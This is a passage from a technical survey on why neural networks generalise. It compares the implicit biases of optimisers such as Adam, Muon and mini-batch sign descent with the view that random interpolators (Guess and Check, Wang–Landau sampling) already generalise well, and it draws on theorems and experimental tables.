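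| Moderate decay | 0.17 to 0.67 | stationarity for the ℓ∞ margin, if the gradient's direction converges and no entry vanishes |
| Weak decay or constant rate | below 0.17 | stationarity for a weighted ℓ2 margin whose weights depend on the run |

The running average of squared gradients explains the last row. With the usual setting, each step multiplies the weight on an old squared gradient by 0.999, or approximately e^(−0.001). Gronich and Vardi prove that outside the strong-decay range, except exactly at its boundary, the training loss falls at half this exponential rate, or by a factor of ten about every 4,600 steps. The gradients shrink at the same rate as the loss, apart from factors that change more slowly, so their squares shrink about as fast as the average discounts old ones. A large gradient from early in training therefore never becomes negligible in the average compared with the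 small recent ones.

Under weak decay, the total contribution of the later gradients is finite. Each parameter's average of squared gradients then settles into a fixed exponential decay, at a level that depends on all its past gradients. From that point, Adam acts like gradient descent with momentum and a permanent, separate learning rate for each parameter. Parameters that had large gradients early on keep a smaller rate. A constant learning rate falls under weak decay whenever L is greater than 2.

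These theorems treat training as a continuous process on the full dataset. In experiments, Gronich and Vardi trained three-layer ReLU networks to tell even from odd digits in 1,024 images. The fastest-decaying schedule gave the largest ℓ∞ margin and the slowest-decaying ones the smallest, as predicted. Restoring the default stability constant made little difference until late in training, when the ℓ2 margin rose and the ℓ∞ margin fell under the faster-decaying schedules. Even then, the order of the schedules by ℓ∞ margin stayed the same until the runs ended, after as many as a million steps. Adam's eventual ℓ2 bias may therefore appear too late to determine which model a finite run returns.

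### Muon in theory and in practice

Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole. In its ideal form, it takes the averaged gradient matrix and sets all its non-zero singular values to 1, keeping its principal directions. This is steepest descent under the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* proves stationarity for a margin that uses the largest spectral norm among the layers. The result applies to smooth homogeneous networks trained with a quickly falling learning rate, and it again assumes that the direction converges with a positive margin.

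The exact operation takes a lot of computation, so practical Muon approximates it. It divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm (the Euclidean length of all its entries taken as one vector) plus a small constant, then applies a polynomial to the singular values five times. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, showed that this approximation changes which solution training converges to. On separable data with a linear classifier, practical Muon converges to the maximum-margin solution under the Frobenius norm, as gradient descent does.

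The stabilising constant again explains the change. When the gradient matrix G is much smaller than the constant, the division gives approximately G divided by the constant. Each round of the polynomial multiplies a singular value near zero by 3.4445, so five rounds multiply it by about 485. The update is then a fixed multiple of G, which is a gradient step. Wu and colleagues prove that the remaining differences add up to a finite amount, which becomes negligible relative to the weights as they grow without limit.

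With the default constant of 10⁻⁷, five rounds keep this simple form only for gradients below roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The theorem therefore applies to the very end of training, and many runs may stop long before then. In the experiments, a larger constant made the change happen earlier.

Removing the constant doesn't restore the spectral bias. Suppose the classifier is a matrix and the only training example is a 2-by-2 matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal. The ratio of the classifier's two diagonal weights is 2 at the Frobenius maximum margin and 1 at the spectral one. Without the constant, the standard polynomial after five rounds gives a ratio between 5/9 and 3/4, which matches neither. A simpler cubic polynomial recovers the spectral margin if the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of training time. Under the schedule that Wu and colleagues analyse, step 300,000 would need 63 rounds instead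 of five. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the standard polynomial can recover the spectral margin with a fixed constant.

### The effect of mini-batches

In practice each step uses a small random part of the data, called a mini-batch. For gradient descent this doesn't change the limit in regression, or in classification if the learning rate is small enough. But it can change the limit for methods that normalise their steps. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) gives an example with two training points where mini-batch sign descent never classifies both correctly.

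Suppose the input (1, −0.5) belongs to class 1 and (0.5, −1) to class 2, and let d be the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. A correct classifier has d·x above zero on the first input and below zero on the second. A sign step, which uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate, moves d along (1, −1) for the first example and along (−1, 1) for the second. If d starts at zero and each step uses one example, d always has the form t(1, −1). Then d·x equals 1.5t on both inputs, so the classifier never gets both right. If each step uses both examples, the gradients combine before the sign is taken. This moves d along (1, 1), which classifies both inputs correctly.

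Momentum helps because it averages gradients from several mini-batches before the step is normalised. Li and colleagues prove that, with momentum, linear classifiers approach the maximum margin to within a gap that shrinks as the batches grow or the averaging period lengthens. With ten mini-batches per pass, their proof requires a momentum parameter of at least 0.9989. This condition is probably much stricter than necessary, because 0.99 was enough to come close to the ℓ2 maximum margin in their experiments with ten mini-batches.

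They also prove that correcting each mini-batch gradient with a full gradient, computed once per pass, removes the gap for any batch size. Without momentum or this correction, steps on single examples can lead to a different kind of solution. In one family of datasets, the limit depends on the number of examples in each class, not on their distance from the boundary.

### When no norm describes the outcome

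One could object that a norm is the wrong way to describe which solutions training favours. This objection needs careful wording, because Vaswani and colleagues prove that every interpolator an optimiser finds in overparameterised linear regression is the smallest one under some quadratic norm. For example, with the training input (1, 2) and target 5, the solution (5, 0) minimises w₁² + 4w₁w₂ + 5w₂² among the weights that fit. But a norm constructed from the solution doesn't explain why training found it. A norm is informative only if it stays the same for many datasets and starting points.

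*Watch Your Step* proves that no such norm exists for Adam under weak decay or a constant rate of the kind described above. Gronich and Vardi consider any function R of the parameters that satisfies mild regularity conditions, not only norms. They ask whether Adam always ends in a direction that is stationary for minimising R subject to fitting the data with margin 1. For deep linear networks with one unit per layer, this is true only if R is constant. For wider linear networks, they prove the same result only for convex R, which is enough to rule out every norm.

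The proof uses datasets of two points in which only one point is closest to the boundary. Gronich and Vardi can make Adam end at any point on a surface of solutions by changing only the starting parameters. All of these points would have to be stationary for R, so R would have to be constant on the surface. Joining such surfaces for different datasets forces R to be constant everywhere. Earlier impossibility results concern other settings. For example, Vardi and Shamir proved one in 2021 for ReLU networks trained with the squared loss.

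Defenders of implicit bias can reply that the selection rule may depend on the whole training run. The same paper gives such a rule. Adam's direction is stationary for an ℓ2 margin with one weight per parameter, and the history of the gradients determines those weights. Unlike the norms of Vaswani and colleagues, the weights come from Adam's running averages rather than from the solution, so an experiment could show that the rule is wrong. Gronich and Vardi took the weights from one run with a constant learning rate and used them to measure the margins of five runs. The run that supplied the weights had the widest margin, as the rule predicts. This did not happen under the strongly decaying schedule, where the theory predicts a different bias.

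Under this reply, the algorithm still makes the choice, but much of the usefulness of the minimum-norm description is lost. In linear regression, the data and the starting point are enough to calculate where gradient descent will end, without running it. For Adam with a constant learning rate, the weights in the margin are known only once training has largely fixed them. To predict which solution Adam will reach, theorists would first need to predict those weights from the data and the starting parameters.

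## The view that most models that fit the data would do

If most of the models that fit the data predict well, the optimiser only has to find one of them, and it hardly matters which. The architecture, meaning the layout of the network and its parameters, would then explain most of the accuracy on new data. This can't be true of every learning problem, since on some convex problems every model that minimises the training loss predicts new data poorly. Supporters of the view claim it for neural networks on the kinds of task people actually give them, and they have theorems for idealised versions of those networks and tasks.

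### Guess and Check

In 2023 Chiang, Ni and colleagues, in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, trained small networks without gradients. One of their methods, Guess and Check, redraws the parameters at random until they fit the training data. On small training sets, the resulting networks predicted about as well as those trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), though later experiments gave conflicting results. They explained their result with the volume hypothesis, which *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) quotes as "good hypothesis classes occupying larger volumes". This means that, among the parameters that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill most of the space.

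Guess and Check follows no gradient and applies no stated criterion, so its accuracy depends only on the data, the network and the distribution of the random draws. Let p be the probability that one draw fits the training data. The procedure then tries about 1/p models before it stops. It draws them without looking at the data, so it resembles a learner that searches a list of 1/p models fixed in advance. For a list of N models, the earlier counting argument limits the error of every model that fits n examples to (ln N + ln(1/δ))/n, with probability at least 1 − δ. Setting N to 1/p gives an error of order

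(ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / n.

One step needs care, because the number of draws depends on the training data and the length of the list must not. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, assume that some setting of the parameters gives the correct label on every input. A draw that computes this target function fits any training set, so the search ends there at the latest. Let p* be the probability that a draw computes the target. It is never larger than p, and it doesn't depend on the training data. They prove that a random interpolator has an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once n exceeds

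(ln(1/p*) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

Suppose that 1,000 weights of 8 bits each are enough to write down the target, and that any further weights in the network don't lower p*. Then p* is at least 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰, and ln(1/p*) is at most 8,000 × 0.693, or 5,545. With 60,000 examples and δ = 1%, the error is at most 5,561/60,000, or about 9%. The procedure might need 10²⁴⁰⁸ draws, so nobody could run it, but the bound depends only on the logarithm of that number.

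A corollary implies that in this example, for almost every training set, fewer than one interpolator in 10³² has an error of 10% or more. Buzaglo and colleagues infer that an algorithm that generalises badly must strongly favour these rare interpolators. Their theorem doesn't rule out such a preference in gradient descent, which doesn't draw its solutions at random.

The bound also fits the random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues, which capacity alone could not explain, because p depends on the labels as well as the network. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) notes that a random function fits n yes-or-no labels with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Any network has the same probability on average over all possible labellings, because each random draw of the network fits exactly one of them. When p is 2⁻ⁿ, ln(1/p) is 0.69n and the bound on the error is 69%, which is higher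 than the 50% error expected from guessing.

### Why a wider network needs few extra examples

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that further weights do not raise the number of examples needed. Many settings of the weights compute the same function. In a network with 100,000 weights of 8 bits, each setting has probability 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, so if only one setting computed the target, the bound would require more than half a million examples before it gave any guarantee.

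Suppose the target is a network with 99 inputs, 10 hidden units and one output, without bias terms. It has 990 incoming and 10 outgoing weights. A randomly drawn network with 1,000 hidden units computes the target if ten specified units have the same weights as the target's units and the other 990 have outgoing weights of zero. Zero has to be one of the 256 values that a weight can take. The 98,010 incoming weights of those 990 units can have any values, because the units don't affect the output. Only 1,990 of the 100,000 weights therefore need specific values.

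The table gives the resulting bounds for 60,000 examples and δ = 1%.

| Hidden units | Weights | Weights that must be right | Bound on the error of a random interpolator | Bound from counting every weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,090 | 10% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,990 | 18% | none |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,990 | none | none |

Each extra hidden unit adds 100 weights to the network but only one to the number that must be right.

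More parameters must be right in deeper networks, because each unit the target doesn't need is connected to every useful unit in the next layer, and the weights on all these connections must be zero. Suppose two successive layers have 1,000 units each and the target needs only 100 in each. About 100,000 of the million weights between them must then be right. Many architectures also multiply each unit's input by a scaling parameter, as batch normalisation does. If that parameter is zero, it can switch off the whole unit, so only about 12,000 parameters must be right, compared with about 10,000 in the target.

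All this depends on a narrow network being able to compute the target, and nobody knows whether real tasks meet that condition. Buzaglo and colleagues use known test errors to estimate how narrow the network would have to be. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with an error of about 25% on ImageNet, the bound would be consistent with a target network with a twentieth as many channels in each layer and about 159,000 parameters. They can't check that such a network exists, and they note that no network has reached zero test error even on handwritten digits. They also extend the theorem to targets that make some mistakes, but the number of examples needed then grows like 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

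### When some training labels are wrong

An interpolator has to memorise every wrong label, and that takes parameters. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, calculate the effect for networks with binary weights and units. A target network gives the correct labels, and noise flips each one independently with probability q. As the data grow, the expected error of a random interpolator on new, equally noisy labels approaches

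2q(1 − q).

With q = 10%, this error is 18%, compared with 10% for the target itself. A model that disagreed with the target on a random tenth of inputs would also have an error of 18%, because its prediction is wrong when either the model or the label differs from the target, but not when both do. Harel and colleagues call this overfitting "tempered", meaning it is neither benign nor catastrophic.

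More data doesn't remove the loss, because it also adds wrong labels to memorise. Recording which labels are wrong takes about H(q) bits per example, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). For q = 10% this is 0.47 bits, so p shrinks roughly like 2^(−0.47n), and ln(1/p)/n approaches a constant instead of zero. If the flips may depend on the input, the same count gives a weaker limit on the error, 1 − 2^(−H(q)), or 28%.

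The theorem covers networks with more weights than examples, but the number of units must be small compared with n. It also requires at least 16 layers and widths above the order of n^(3/4). Harel and colleagues concede that these requirements may be impractical for real datasets.

### From parameters to functions

Counting the units that a target doesn't need is one way to show that random draws favour simple functions. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured this preference directly in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. The parameter-function map takes each parameter vector to the function the network computes with those parameters. Drawing the parameters at random therefore gives each function f a probability P(f), equal to its share of the parameter space.

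Their network had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions, and the network can compute almost all of them. In samples of up to ten billion draws, the frequency of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. By this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1%, whereas a uniform choice would give it 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The probabilities of all the functions would span 39 orders of magnitude, but most of that range is extrapolated, because even ten billion draws can reveal only the most frequent functions.

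The frequent functions were all simple, in the sense that a compression algorithm could greatly shorten the list of their 128 answers. This agrees with a bound from algorithmic information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) approximates the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b depend on the map but not on f. The bound doesn't prove that a given map is biased, but it does imply that functions with a high probability must be simple.

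Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* that the number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K. Complex functions therefore dominate unless the preference for simple ones is strong enough that P(f), the probability of each function, falls at least as fast as their number grows. If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−K), every level of complexity is about equally likely. If P(f) fell only like 2^(−0.9K), the functions of complexity 120 would together be 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely as those of complexity 20.

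Mingard and colleagues then weakened the preference for simple functions, without changing the optimiser, by increasing the standard deviation of the randomly drawn weights in tanh networks. They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. With a standard deviation of 1, all levels of complexity were about equally likely before training, and the trained networks predicted simple targets well. With a standard deviation of 8, the trained networks did much worse on the same targets, although the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one before training. Both kinds of network did badly on complex targets. Raising the standard deviation also increased the test error on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

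SGD evidently didn't make up for the weaker preference. But the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the architecture from that of the optimiser, because the standard deviation also sets the scale of the initial weights. In the linear model with weights u² − v², that scale alone determined whether gradient descent found the minimum-ℓ2 or the minimum-ℓ1 solution.

Applying results about randomly drawn networks to trained ones requires a further assumption. Valle Pérez and colleagues explicitly assume that SGD samples almost uniformly from the networks that fit the training data exactly. Mingard and colleagues claim only that this is roughly true, but close enough to explain why overparameterised networks generalise at all. They allow that the optimiser helps explain why one good network outperforms another, and they think its biases account for much of the recent progress in large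 models such as GPT-4.

### Random interpolators with no error

Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, reach a stronger conclusion in regression without noise. They prove that a random interpolator has an error of exactly zero, with probability 1, once the number of examples reaches

(dimension of the parameter space) − (dimension of the set of parameters that compute the target) + 1.

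Each training example adds an equation that an interpolator's parameters must satisfy. Parameters that compute the target satisfy it automatically, but each new equation lowers the dimension of the set of other interpolators by at least one. Eventually that set has a lower dimension than the set of parameters that compute the target. A randomly drawn interpolator then computes the target with probability 1, just as a random point on a surface misses any given curve with probability 1.

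For example, suppose the model is sin(wx), with one weight w between 0 and 10, and the true weight is 1. The parameter space has dimension 1 and the single correct weight has dimension 0, so the formula gives two examples. After one example at x = 1, the weights 1, 2.14, 7.28 and 8.42 all fit, and a random choice among them is probably wrong. A second example at x = 1.5 leaves only w = 1. If the second input were 2 instead, the weight 7.28 would also fit. The theorem requires inputs from a continuous distribution, so such coincidences have probability zero. It also requires that the network can compute the target and that its activation functions are analytic, meaning that they have a convergent power series around every point, which is true of tanh but not ReLU.

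The result is useful only if many parameter settings compute the target. In linear regression only one does, so the formula requires p + 1 examples for p weights, and the theorem gives no guarantee in the overparameterised case. For deep networks without activation functions, Yoshida and colleagues derive a limit of one example more than the number of parameters in the target network, however large the trained network is. This is less impressive than it sounds, because such a network computes a linear function plus a constant, and that many examples already determine the function uniquely, so every network that fits them is correct.

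Their theorem for ordinary fully connected networks is more informative. If the earlier target with 10 hidden units and the trained network with 1,000 both have bias terms, the trained network has 101,001 parameters, but 2,002 examples are enough for a random interpolator to be exactly right. That number is close to the 1,990 weights in the table because both proofs count the parameters that extra units leave free.

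Real training stops a little short of an exact fit. Yoshida and colleagues show that a random point within a small distance r of the interpolators has a loss of at most a constant times r², except with a probability of order r. They don't give the constant in that probability, so it is unclear how close to an exact fit a real run would have to get.

### Width and depth

The bounds for ordinary fully connected networks weaken as the trained network gets wider, and the table shows no guarantee at 10,000 hidden units. In 2025 Alexander and colleagues showed that the problem is real, and not just a limit of the proofs, in at least one setting, matrix factorisation, where the model learns a matrix as a product of other matrices. They proved that Guess and Check generalises worse as the factors get wider, and that gradient descent does better there. As far as they know, this is the first proven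 case of that kind. They also proved that Guess and Check generalises better as the number of factors grows. Their analysis includes versions with nonlinear activation functions.

For example, a two-by-two matrix might have (1, 2) as its first row and 2 as the first entry of its second row, with the last entry missing. If the matrix has rank one, so that its rows are multiples of each other, the missing entry is 4. We can model the matrix as AB, where A has k columns and B has k rows, and draw the entries of A and B from a normal distribution with mean zero. If k is 1, AB always has rank one, so every interpolator (a choice of A and B that fits the three known entries) gives 4. If k is large, each entry of AB is a sum of many random terms, and the four entries are almost independent. Fitting three of them then gives almost no information about the fourth, and the interpolators' values for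 it scatter around zero.

Adding more factors has the opposite effect. Multiplying many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the others, so the product is close to rank one and the missing entry tends towards 4. Gradient descent depends less on depth, because it often has its own bias towards low rank.

### Volume depends on the parameters

Rewriting a model in different parameters changes how much volume each function occupies, even if the model can still compute all the same functions. If a weight w is uniform between −1 and 1, it lies within 0.1 of zero 10% of the time. If the model instead stores a number u, uniform over the same range, and computes w as u³, then w lies within 0.1 of zero 46% of the time.

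Buzaglo and colleagues acknowledge that their results rely heavily on the parameterisation, and they describe a change that would remove the benefit. Suppose 100 bits describe a model, but only the bits up to the first end marker count. A model with a 10-bit description, marker included, then takes up at least one in 1,024 of all the strings, because the other 90 bits can be anything. If only strings that stop at the marker are allowed, and all of them are equally likely, the models are the same but short descriptions are no longer favoured. The number of examples needed then depends on the longest description allowed.

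Supporters of the volume hypothesis can reply that people train networks in a few standard parameterisations, so those are the ones that matter. Valle Pérez and colleagues also found that the distribution they drew the weights from had very little effect on the probabilities in their ReLU network. With tanh units, however, the standard deviation of the weights made a large difference. So if the architecture explains generalisation, "architecture" has to include the network's parameterisation and the scale of its random weights.

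### Simplicity as the explanation

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, object that whether a network generalises well depends on the correct answers outside the training set, which neither the network nor the training data determine.

The earlier network with 128 possible inputs, trained on 64 of them, shows the difficulty. A second target could agree with the first on those 64 inputs and give the opposite answer on all the others. The interpolators and their volumes would be the same for both targets, but an interpolator that errs on 5% of the unseen inputs under the first target would err on 95% of them under the second. If good solutions are common for one target, they must be rare for the other, and nothing in the training set distinguishes the two cases.

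Pakman and colleagues therefore regard volume as either tautological or ill-defined as a basic explanation. Simplicity bias avoids this problem because the network and the distribution of its parameters determine P(f) before anyone chooses a target. Given this bias, good solutions are plentiful whenever the target is simple enough, so the volume hypothesis follows from simplicity bias. One can still measure whether good solutions fill most of the volume on a particular task.

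This objection doesn't apply to the theorems, because they already include a condition on the target, such as that a narrow network computes it. It is still unexplained why real tasks would have targets that are simple in the way networks favour. There is also no settled way to measure this simplicity. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared several measures of complexity, including compressed length and the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, and found that they were correlated but not identical. Which of them best captures the regularities of real tasks is an open question.

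## Are good solutions common or rare?

Researchers can test the two views by drawing a network at random from those that fit the training data and comparing it with a trained one. If the architecture explains most of the accuracy on new data, the random network should predict about as well as the trained one. If the optimiser explains it, the random network should do clearly worse, because training must have led to an unusually good solution. Experiments since 2022 have produced both results.

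Bad interpolators exist. In *Loss landscape is all you need*, a set of slides on their experiments, Chiang, Ni and colleagues report that one of their networks can fit its training images perfectly and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. Researchers disagree about how much of the space such networks fill, and about what counts as good. A random interpolator can be far better than both the worst one and guessing, but still worse than a trained network.

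### Random draws with a handful of examples

Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, a small image classifier with somewhat more than 10,000 parameters, to tell apart two classes of MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. Their method, Guess and Check, drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, repeating until the network fitted all the training images. They used only 2 to 32 training images because the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the number of images. If the network fitted labels no more often than random guessing, the method would need about four billion draws for 32 images in two classes, and 10⁶⁰⁰ for 600 images in ten classes.

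Chiang and colleagues found that random networks matched those trained by SGD only when the networks had similar training losses. Because larger weights alone can lower the loss, they first rescaled every layer to a standard size, then compared random and trained networks within narrow bands of the normalised loss. Without the bands, according to the slides, SGD "would perform much much better", because most random networks have higher losses.

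Comparing only networks with similar normalised losses leaves out any advantage that SGD gains by reaching low losses more often, and the comparison should include that advantage. A low normalised loss means roughly that the training examples lie far from the decision boundary, and gradient descent tends towards such wide margins.

For larger training sets and more classes, Chiang and colleagues replaced Guess and Check with searches that use no gradients, such as one that changes a single weight at a time. These searches also reached accuracies similar to SGD's. According to the slides, this result doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis, because a search may have biases of its own.

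Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein repeated the comparison in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* and traced the earlier result partly to the starting weights. Starting weights between −1 and 1 make the network's outputs so large that the loss is nearly zero as soon as every example is on the correct side. The gradients are then tiny, and SGD almost stops while the decision boundary is still close to some examples.

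Each method produced 2,000 LeNets that fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, the average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for the random draws of Guess and Check. With Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that scales the starting weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and Check did not benefit, because rescaling a whole layer of these networks does not change their predictions.

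They also started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but further training improved the test accuracy of almost all of them.

Peleg and Hein's other objection is to how Chiang and colleagues normalised the loss. To measure how far an example lies from the decision boundary, one should divide the network's output by the fastest rate at which that output can change with the input. Chiang and colleagues instead divided by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, which is never smaller than this rate but can be much larger, especially in wide networks. For example, a matrix that leaves 100 directions unchanged and removes all others stretches no input, but its Frobenius norm is 10. A wider network can therefore have a larger true margin than a narrower one with the same normalised loss. Chiang and colleagues had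 reported that random networks improve with width at a fixed normalised loss. When Peleg and Hein divided by an estimate of the actual rate of change, the trend reversed.

They therefore based their main conclusions on plain test accuracy, which needs no normalisation. With up to 32 training images from MNIST and 24 from CIFAR-10, widening the network improved the accuracy of networks trained with SGD but made little difference to randomly drawn networks. The probability that a randomly drawn network fits the data also stayed about the same. Adding layers lowered the accuracy of randomly drawn networks, while the accuracy of SGD-trained networks either did not improve or also fell. They attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser and the harm from depth to the architecture, but they don't claim that depth is harmful with more training data.

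The architecture still explains much of the accuracy in these experiments. Guessing between two digits gives 50% accuracy, so random interpolators, at 82.8%, achieved about 70% of the improvement over guessing that well-initialised SGD did.

### Counting networks instead of drawing them

To study larger training sets, researchers borrowed the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics. Published in 2001, it estimates how many states of a system have each possible energy. For neural networks, the states are parameter settings, and training and test accuracy replace energy. The algorithm then estimates g(A, Q), the number of networks with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. Where the weights are real numbers, g is a volume instead of a count, and its logarithm is called the entropy.

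Suppose there are only two groups of networks, one with a million members and one with ten. A random walk that changes a few weights at a time, and accepts every change, would spend about one step in 100,000 in the small group. Now suppose the walk always accepts a move into the small group but accepts a move out of it with a probability of only 10/1,000,000. It then spends equal time in both. In general, this happens if the probability of accepting a move from (A, Q) to (A′, Q′) is

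min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)).

The group sizes are unknown at first, so the algorithm learns them during the walk. It starts by setting every estimate g to 1. After each step it multiplies the estimate for the current group by a factor f, initially e ≈ 2.718, which makes the walk less likely to visit that group in future. Once the walk has visited all groups about equally often, the algorithm replaces f by its square root and starts counting visits again. When f is almost 1, the estimates hardly change, and their ratios approximate the ratios of the group sizes. The walk can therefore measure groups that are far too rare for Guess and Check to find.

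*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) applied the method to a toy problem with 40 training points on two interlocking spirals. The networks had three or four hidden layers of six or eight units, for a total of 116 to 258 parameters. At the same training loss, test accuracy averaged 83% to 87% over the whole volume of solutions but only 71% to 78% for networks trained with Adam, a gap of 9 to 12 points. Typical solutions improved with depth and got worse with width, the opposite of what Peleg and Hein later found for trained networks. Zhang used one learning rate and no mini-batches, so a better-tuned optimiser might have narrowed the gap.

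Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, extended the approach to four machine-learning tasks. They combined it with molecular dynamics, which uses the gradient of the loss to explore the parameter space more efficiently. They found that, at low training loss, the networks occupying the largest volume often predicted as well as those trained with carefully optimised SGD, or better, which they call the high-entropy advantage. In the version published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in April 2026, they add that the advantage is stronger in narrower networks. In one example it faded when the layers were 1,000 units wide.

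*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) found an even larger advantage in grokking, where a network fits its training data long before it predicts new data well. The paper compares gradient training to cooling a liquid so quickly that it turns into glass before it can reach equilibrium. Training then gets stuck among solutions that generalise badly, even though solutions that generalise well fill more of the space. An optimiser based on the Wang–Landau method removed the delay. The bias of gradient training can therefore be harmful, at least on tasks and settings where grokking occurs.

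### Between 30 and 600 examples

Pakman and colleagues suggested that the results conflict because Peleg and Hein used very small training sets and Yang and colleagues used larger ones. They applied the Wang–Landau method to training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, divided equally among ten classes. The images came from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures.

Every weight in the networks is either +1 or −1, so a network with N weights has 2ᴺ possible settings. The base network has 75,958 weights, in a layer of six image filters, a hidden layer of 64 units and an output layer. The deeper network has a second layer of filters, and the wider one has 128 hidden units. Each step of the random walk flipped between three and nine weights. To save time, the walk covered only networks that made at most five training errors and whose test accuracy fell within a ten-point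 range around the most common value. Several walks covered overlapping parts of that range and occasionally exchanged networks. The longest calculation still took 645 hours (nearly four weeks).

For comparison, they trained networks of the same kind with the Adam optimiser, using either the full training set or mini-batches at each step. Each table cell gives the test accuracy in per cent for random interpolators, full-batch training and mini-batch training, in that order. For random interpolators, this is the most common test accuracy among networks with no training errors.

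| Images and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
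| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

The gap between random and trained networks is smaller at 300 examples than at 30 in all twelve comparisons. With the base network on MNIST, for example, the advantage of full-batch training falls from 30.2 points at 30 examples to 16.6 at 300 and 13.5 at 600. From 300 to 600 examples, however, the gap grows in four of the twelve comparisons. For the deeper network on MNIST, it rises from 8.3 to 12.6 points with full-batch training and from 6.5 to 7.1 with mini-batches. On Fashion-MNIST, the mini-batch gap rises by about one point for the base network and by less than one for the deeper one. Repeated training runs varied by several points in these four cases, so the increases may be due to chance.

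Whether the advantage is disappearing also depends on how it is measured. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the gap in points must eventually shrink if both accuracies keep rising. On MNIST, random interpolators of the base network make 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch networks at 30 examples and 2.2 times as many at 600. This ratio also rises between these sizes for the other two networks on MNIST, but it falls for all three on Fashion-MNIST. However, random interpolators of the base network on MNIST improve on the 10% accuracy expected from guessing by 38% as much as full-batch networks do at 30 examples, and by 83% as much at 600.

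Gradient training also remains much more data-efficient. In every row, random interpolators with 600 examples do worse than networks trained on 300 with either full batches or mini-batches. The randomness of mini-batches doesn't explain this, since full-batch training does better than mini-batch training in 16 of 18 cases.

Pakman and colleagues found that the distribution of test accuracies narrows as the training set grows. They interpret this to mean that volume effects matter more with more data, while the optimiser matters most when data are scarce. A narrower distribution also means that a smaller share of networks beat the typical one by a given number of points. With 600 training examples, the trained networks are still at least 5.4 points better on average, so they belong to an unusual minority.

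It is uncertain how far these results apply to ordinary networks. Binary weights can't be zero, so these networks can't switch off spare units in the way the bound on Guess and Check relies on. Rescaling and the size of the starting weights, which made a large difference to Peleg and Hein's results, also work differently when every weight has the same magnitude. The 600 images are only 1% of the MNIST training set, and extrapolating from three sizes can't show whether the gap goes to zero.

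The effect of width also differs between the studies. Random interpolators of the wider binary network are better than those of the base network in five of the six comparisons, and about the same in the sixth. Peleg and Hein found almost no effect, while Zhang found that width makes typical solutions worse. Alexander and colleagues proved the same for matrix factorisation in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025).

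### Linear classifiers, where theory gives the distribution

Chen and El Alaoui avoid the difficulty of sampling by studying linear classifiers, for which they can calculate the whole distribution. A classifier is a direction θ in d dimensions, and there are α training examples per dimension, or n = αd in total. In one of their two models of the data, each class forms a round cloud with variance 1 in every direction. The two clouds are centred on opposite sides of the origin, each at a distance √λ along a true direction θ*. In the other model there is a single cloud, and the probability of each label depends on the input's position along θ*. The number λ is the signal strength.

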